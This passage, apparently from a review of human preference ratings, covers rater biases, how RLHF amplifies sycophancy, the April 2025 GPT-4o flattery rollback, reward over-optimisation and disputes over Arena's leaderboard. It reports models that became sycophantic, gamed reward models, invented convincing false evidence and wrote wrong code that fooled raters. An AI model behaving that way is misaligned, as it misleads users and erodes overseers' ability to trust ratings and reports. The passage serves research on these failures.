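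The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. Still, random error is a poor explanation for the mismatch, because it changes with the tone of the answer. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but that alone doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, since better answers may warrant a more assertive tone.

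A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect their judgements about specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored it lower than the other answer over 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked it down for factual mistakes and self-contradiction, though neither depends on whether the answer matches the prompt. Separate scores for accuracy, relevance and style may therefore not reflect separate judgements.

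Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, or having several raters judge each answer and combining their ratings carefully. Training might teach raters to check confident claims, which averaging ratings alone can't do.

### What users have heard about the model

Users can form an opinion of a model before they see any of its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a description of their model's capabilities. It was accurate for a third of them, exaggerated the capabilities for another third, and understated them for the rest. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5.

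Each participant then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on one scale and its intelligence on another, both before and after the session.

Before using the model, people who had read an overly flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an overly modest one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

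Morabito and colleagues also found that people's impressions improved when the model met or exceeded their expectations. A rise of one standard deviation in met expectations went with a rise of about half a standard deviation in the change of impression (standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.50 for intelligence). Task performance did not significantly predict the change in either impression (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, respectively).

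Quality may still influence ratings. The analysis predicts the *change* in a person's impression, and someone who expects a strong model and gets one has no reason to change their mind. Their rating could be high both times because the model is good. The experiment shows that descriptions influence impressions, but these coefficients don't measure how closely the final ratings track performance.

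The measure of performance was also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human graders, who agreed with each other just as weakly. For work produced with GPT models, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Such noise can hide a real relationship, and so can a small sample. With 162 participants, a measured coefficient of 0.11 is compatible with a true value of about 0.26. Each model had only 27 participants, and each combination of model and description had nine. The experiment lasted one session, and the researchers did not correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons.

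Morabito and colleagues argue that public leaderboards also measure expectations, but their experiment doesn't test this directly. Their participants rated a named model after working with it, while Arena's voters compare two answers and see the names only after voting. The results apply better to satisfaction surveys and thumbs-up buttons in products, where users know which model they are using. Hiding the name helps reduce the influence of expectations, provided the rater can't guess it from the model's style.

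### Scores and choices can disagree

The form of the question also affects the result. People may choose option A over option B but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. Psychologists have documented such reversals since the early 1970s. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same effect in ratings of language model answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers, and also asked people to compare the same answers in pairs and either choose one or call them equal.

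The scores and the choices matched in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. Most of the mismatches were ties under one method but not the other. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, which is about a third of those where neither method produced a tie.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the verdict of three others, using the same form of question, they agreed 62.7% of the time, counting a case as half an agreement when only one side called a tie. But the form of the question also seemed to affect which qualities people noticed. In one example, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. When people scored the answers individually, they marked the dense answer down because it didn't seem to follow the instructions.

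The researchers then tested whether the question format could affect a comparison between systems. They trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise choices. To get enough training data, they used judgements from GPT-3.5 instead of people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the same small language model, and human raters judged the selected answers against those of a stronger model. The table shows how much each reward model improved the win rate over picking an answer at random.

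| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choosing between two answers | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Scoring each answer from 1 to 7 | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The system trained on choices was well ahead when people chose between two answers, but the system trained on scores led by 0.7 points when people scored answers individually. That lead is too small to establish a winner on 553 prompts, but a developer who used only scores would have had no reason to prefer the system that won the pairwise test. Collecting more ratings in either format would not show which format better reflects quality.

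### What people value and what they reward

Ratings can also be compared with what people say they want. PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety before they chatted with any models. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared these priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 answers.

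Participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 on average, and factuality at 88.7. The survey had no question about length, but of the twelve text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 extra points, and lists and headings with 1.9. Phrases of refusal, or reminders that the writer is an AI, were associated with a loss of 2.1 points.

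This doesn't show that people reward padding, because the answers were short, with a median of 57 words, and the longer ones may have contained more useful information. The association was also weaker later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model. In those comparisons, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with an increase of only 1.8 points.

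Chen and colleagues next asked whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They found no reliable link on average when they used simple text measures of the quality. But when they used other participants' perceptions of the models, they found that people did give higher scores to models seen as strong on the qualities they cared about. Someone who put factuality first, for example, tended to favour models that others considered factual.

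The text measures were crude, which could explain why they showed no link. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words without checking whether any claim was true. The participants' perceptions have a different weakness, since people also perceived longer answers as more factual. Someone who values accuracy can therefore choose the answer that seems most accurate and be influenced by its length without knowing it.

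This influence may not show in the reasons people give for their choices. Participants' explanations closely matched the qualities they perceived in the answer, but were only weakly related to measured features such as length. A developer who wants to know what created an impression therefore has to examine the text separately.

People whose feedback in earlier conversations had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ratings, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave length.

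Together, the twelve features, the model's identity and the answer's position on the screen explained 25.6% of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt. The rest includes random error, individual taste and everything the features did not measure, such as whether the answer was true.

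## What does training on ratings do to their errors?

A slight bias among raters can become a near-constant pattern in a model trained on their ratings. RLHF pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, so if flattery slightly raises the reward on every prompt, training favours flattery on every prompt.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

RLHF maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

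$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the optimum because the objective for one prompt equals $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

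Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and raters pick the flattering answer in 62% of comparisons with a plain one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148. The odds start at 30 to 70 and end at about 64 to 1, so flattering answers make up about 98% of the output.

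The penalty does little to stop this. A model that wrote only flattering answers would pay 0.1 × ln(1/0.3), or 0.12, and its average reward would rise by 0.35. A larger $\beta$ weakens the effect:

| $\beta$ | Multiplier on the odds of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, that the gap is the same on every prompt, that nobody has rescaled the rewards, and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that, apart from the effect of flattery, flattering and plain answers earn the same range of rewards.

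The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose one plain answer in ten is outstanding and earns a reward of 1, while flattering answers earn 0.5 and the other plain answers earn 0. Flattering answers still have the higher average reward. Their share rises from 30% to 38% when $\beta$ is 1, but falls to about 3% when $\beta$ is 0.1, because stronger training favours the answers with the highest reward, and those are plain.

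Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let $p$ be the share of starting answers that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those answers, and $m_0$ the average among the rest. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When training is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough to tell whether agreement increases. When training is strong, a few very high-scoring answers can determine whether it does.

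Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model is confident and hardly ever gives in to the user. This gives only limited protection. In the example with a gap of 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, training raises the share of flattering answers from 1% to 60%.

### Why models agree with their users

Sycophancy grows in this way only if the reward model favours agreement. According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2023 study of preference data led by Mrinank Sharma found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. That study and later ones also found that some kinds of sycophancy became stronger after RLHF. But most of this evidence was observational, so it couldn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training algorithm.

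Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models directly, using factual questions with known answers. In one version, the prompt included a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models.

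On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

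The 30–40% figure applies to prompts that the researchers built around a wrong belief, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use. They also told the model which side to take in the answers to be scored, and it may write different answers without that instruction.

Raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. Arena votes and thumbs ratings both come from the person who wrote the prompt.

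Raters can prefer agreeing answers most of the time without producing a reward model biased towards agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one, so a few pairs in which the agreeing answer almost always loses can outweigh many in which it wins slightly more often than not. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous and obvious. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction overall.

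### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including newer data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

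The formula for the optimum shows how a change in the mix of signals could have such a large effect. Suppose again that 30% of starting answers flatter and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the main reward is 0.2 points lower for flattering answers than for the others, training reduces their share to about 5%. If a new signal adds 0.4 points to flattering answers, they score 0.2 points higher than the others, and training raises their share to 76% instead. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

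Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and decided to launch.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users' thumbs ratings had pushed the model towards flattery during training, users would probably also favour the flattering model in a test.

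The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and try some updates on volunteers first.

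OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown. It is clearer that the A/B tests failed, because users rated the model well and OpenAI withdrew it four days after the rollout began.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model also makes mistakes that the raters did not make, and strong training can exploit them. The reward model's score then keeps rising while the quality it is meant to predict stalls or falls.

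Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in the GPT-3 era in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this gold model to train and test smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

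The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

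Part of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting on random error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then average only 1 point above the mean on the gold score. Gao and colleagues note that such noise would slow the gains in the gold score but never reverse them. The fall in the gold score must have another cause, such as larger errors on answers unlike those in the training data.

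The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results too.

More ratings allow more training before the peak, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

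$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the developer wastes some of the information in the ratings. If it is much larger, the developer risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The formula fitted the results well, although for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ did about equally well.

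Aouad and colleagues also tried labels with 33.6% of the choices reversed at random. The same pattern held, although the fit was a little looser, which is encouraging for training on careless ratings.

None of these experiments measures a bias that raters share. They compare a proxy with a gold score or GPT-4's verdicts, either of which they treat as the truth. If raters like flattery, a gold model trained on their ratings will score it highly too, and that score may keep rising as the answers get worse.

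### Length and formatting

Reward models easily pick up on length and layout. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and rejected answers in several datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the chosen answers and 32% of the rejected ones. The length gap was larger on another benchmark, where GPT-4 chose the answers: the chosen ones averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239.

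Good answers may simply tend to be longer and use more lists. Zhang and colleagues compared answers that contained bold text or a list with copies that didn't, to isolate the effect of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. The researchers ran this test only on models, so their evidence about people is still correlational.

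They then tested how little biased data it takes to change a reward model. They removed every example containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred answers with lists 51% of the time, which is close to no preference. Next, they added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, and marked the one with the list as better. Adding just 0.14% more data of this kind raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of similar data about bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

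These additions had an unusually strong influence because they were the reward model's only examples of the feature, and they all showed the same preference. In a real dataset, lists appear in both chosen and rejected answers, and the two answers usually differ in content as well. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from very few examples when nothing else in the data contradicts it.

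A Llama model that already tended to use bold text and lists used more of them after DPO, even when the reward model was trained on the data without those features. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training amplified this formatting bias most. One of them reached about the same level of bias after 20,000 training pairs as ordinary DPO did after 60,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

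### When raters can't check the answer

Developers can spot too many bullet points by reading a few answers, but they will find it harder to notice that a model has become better at defending wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this change in two small models that are now obsolete.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one that imitated human judgements of similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

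Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to the questions, and ten students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

Training made people approve more answers in all three experiments, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but hardly changed how many were correct. The raters also became less accurate:

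| Training reward | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first experiment, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They tried at least as hard with the trained models, using the full three minutes on questions as they had before training and spending slightly longer on programs. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one's inventions were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong.

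Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward models were given the question, the options and the argument but none of the passage, so they could not check the argument against it. Training could therefore mainly reward arguments that sounded good.

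In their rerun, Chandna and colleagues found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then repeated the Arena-vote experiment with complete passages, a newer model that could read them, and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

They blame the missing text for the original result. However, when they kept the new model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so some of the difference must come from the new model or their other changes. They did not repeat the part with human raters, and they reran only one of the three experiments. In the programming experiment, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problems, a milder fault.

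Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source either, but their paper doesn't mention this choice. The human results are still valid measurements of how these particular models affected raters, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. The two sets of results fit the narrower conclusion that giving correct answers is a good way to earn reward when the model has enough information to find them and the reward model has enough to recognise them, but that when neither does, persuasiveness is the main thing training can still improve.

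*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that approval rose and honesty fell after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In the Marketplace test, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

### Correcting the reward

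One remedy is to separate the bias from the rest of the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to produce two scores, whose sum had to predict the raters' choices. A further training term pushed one score to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it. The aim is to discard the formatting score and train on the other. They checked the result on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, after removing pairs that formatting might have influenced:

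| Reward model | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, hard chat | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| Formatted answers deleted from the data | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 81.4% |

The two-score model lost almost all of its preference for formatting and very little accuracy. Deleting formatted answers reduced the bias equally well but removed 57% of the training pairs, which made the reward model worse at scoring answers. The researchers did not train a language model with the corrected reward.

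This method works only for features that a developer has thought of and can count. Zhang and colleagues also tested a public reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, and found that its preference for lists had grown from 68.5% to 84%. Removing a known bias can also leave over-optimisation in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length did not reduce it and may have made it worse.

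To limit sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They derive $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ as the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the example with 30% flattering answers, this penalty is 0.5, equal to the raters' bias, and the share stays at 30%. The penalty prevents an increase but does not reduce the sycophancy already in the starting model. Shapira and colleagues did not test it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

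The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and an answer can support a belief by leaving things out. Training against a faulty detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

Raising $\beta$ strengthens the penalty on divergence without needing a detector, but it holds back good changes along with bad ones. Keeping flattering answers below 35% in the example would require a $\beta$ of about 2.2. An answer that deserves one extra point of reward would then become only about 1.6 times as likely relative to the others. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

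Developers can also combine several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of this method, one of which concludes that it reduces the exploitation of reward models but doesn't eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same ratings will tend to share the raters' biases, and comparing their scores can't reveal an error they all make.

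More accurate ratings would address the cause of the problem. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. People can rate answers that accurately only if they have the time and skill to check them. Raters in this study had practice and bonus payments, but they accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong answers even before RLHF.

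Language models could help raters by pointing out flaws, writing test cases, splitting a task into smaller parts, or debating each other in front of them. Wen and colleagues listed these methods in 2024, but noted that most studies of them had not included the subtle, misleading errors that raters are most likely to miss.

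## How far can preference leaderboards be trusted?

If most voters share a bias, a leaderboard built on their votes will reflect it. A leaderboard can also misreport what its voters prefer, for example when developers publish only their best results or when there are too few votes to separate two closely matched models. Most research on these problems concerns Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023 and is now a company.

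### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Anyone can vote on Arena, and LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million users a month in 150 countries. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that users cast about 86% of them after a single prompt and its two answers.

Arena calls each comparison a battle, and its software chooses the two models. Under the policy Arena (2026) published in April, every battle includes at least one model that is open to the public, and at least 20% of battles are between two such models. Up to 80% of battles can therefore include an unreleased model. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena shows new and leading ones more often. A model joins the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

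Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reweights them, so showing some pairs of models more often does not by itself raise or lower a score. Since September 2025, it has also discarded votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The fit can include extra terms, which Arena uses for "style control". This is an attempt to separate a model's appeal from the length and formatting of its answers, such as headings, lists and bold text. With one style feature, the formula becomes

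$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_i - r_j) + \gamma(z_i - z_j)]}}$$

Here $r$ is a model's score, $z$ is a feature such as answer length, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Voters compare the same two models many times, and the difference in length between the answers varies, so the fit can estimate the effect of length separately from the strength of the models.

Suppose a model wins 55% of its battles against a rival, a lead of 35 Elo points, and its answers are always longer than the rival's. If, according to the fit, the extra length alone would win 53% of battles, style control removes 21 of the 35 points. How many places the model drops depends on how many other models have scores in that range.

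Style control can overcorrect, because longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. It also can't adjust for flattery or a confident tone unless someone finds a way to measure them. In August 2025, Arena turned style control off by default on its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

Arena has used the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias before it published scores that included these votes.

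### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI developer Cohere and several universities. The paper used data on 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased variants on Arena under anonymous labels and then published only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

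If a developer tests many variants of a model and keeps only the highest score, that score tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. When each variant gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, the standard error of its score is about 11 Elo points. The top score among 27 equally good variants will then be about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes per variant, it will be about 13 points too high.

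In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated that private testing boosts a model's score by around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It rejected the suggestion that private testing could add more than 100 points, arguing that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

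LMArena's estimate is plausible for luck alone, since the same calculation gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants. But variants can also differ in how much voters like them. If one variant is friendlier than the rest and voters like that, new votes will confirm its lead, however large. In effect, the developer is using best-of-n sampling on whole models, with Arena's voters in place of a reward model.

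Arena's operators said, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that helping models optimise for the preferences of millions of people was a good thing. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people like, but if votes are used as a proxy for accurate or useful answers, developers can over-optimise for them.

### Llama 4 Maverick

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on a preference leaderboard in April 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had customised this version to appeal to voters and released a different one for download. Surge AI says the experimental version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but never gave a straightforward reply.

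Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules. The original votes may have accurately recorded what voters liked, but people could learn little from the score about the model they could use.

### Unequal access to data

Developers also get data from battles and can use it to train their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

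LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The paper's figures for its two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's total.

When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in their model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the live site. It also says that around 70% of its prompts each month are new, which limits the value of memorising old ones. A model can still learn what kind of answer voters like without having seen the prompt.

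The researchers also complained that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the scores of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model counts last year's wins as evidence of current strength, but voters may now write different kinds of prompts. A retired model has no new battles that could correct its score.

LMArena denied giving anyone special treatment. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. It also said Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Cohere had submitted some of these for the study.

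### What Arena has changed

Arena has adopted some of the paper's recommendations but not the ones that would restrict private testing most:

| Recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants, including private ones | Only the developer sees the results for an unreleased model, and it can withdraw the model during testing |
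| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several, with no fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena's earlier sampling rule partly matched the paper's recommendation. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that September, public models with higher or more uncertain scores appeared more often. The 2026 policy no longer mentions uncertainty, but new models, whose scores tend to be the least certain, still get extra battles.

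To deal with lucky scores, Arena also labels a score "preliminary" if the model gained its votes before release. It removes the label after enough new votes, though its policy doesn't specify a number. To prevent another case like Maverick, Arena now requires a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model is different, it is removed from the leaderboard until Arena can test the new version.

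### Who gains from the dispute

Both the critics and the operators have commercial interests. Cohere's models compete on Arena, and its researchers say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than proprietary ones. Surge sells expert evaluation, an alternative to Arena's crowd voting.

Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and said that annualised revenue from evaluations had passed $30 million by December 2025. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, that revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. These sales give Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, but neither Surge nor *The Leaderboard Illusion* presents evidence that a payment has changed a rank. Outsiders can check some of Arena's work because it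 publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes.

Surge mainly criticises the voters. In December 2025 it reported that it had analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52%. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area.

The example shows that voters can reward an obvious error, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes or whether its judges knew which answer had won. If every vote was a choice between two answers, a coin toss would have agreed with Surge about as often as the voters did. But Chen and colleagues found that when Arena voters picked a winner, they chose the higher-rated model about two thirds of the time, even when the ratings came from other weeks. Voters therefore don't choose at random, but their consistent preferences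 could be for confident or attractive answers as well as for correct ones.

Surge also says that voters spend two seconds on each comparison, but gives no timing data. Even careful graders often disagree, as GDPval's experts did in 29% of cases.

### How many votes a small lead needs

Suppose one model would win 52% of battles against another in the long run. This is a lead of about 14 Elo points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, Arena would need about this many votes:

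$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\,\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance from a 50% win rate, in this case 0.02. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the test's power. The answer is 4,900 votes, not counting ties. Halving the lead makes the required number four times as large:

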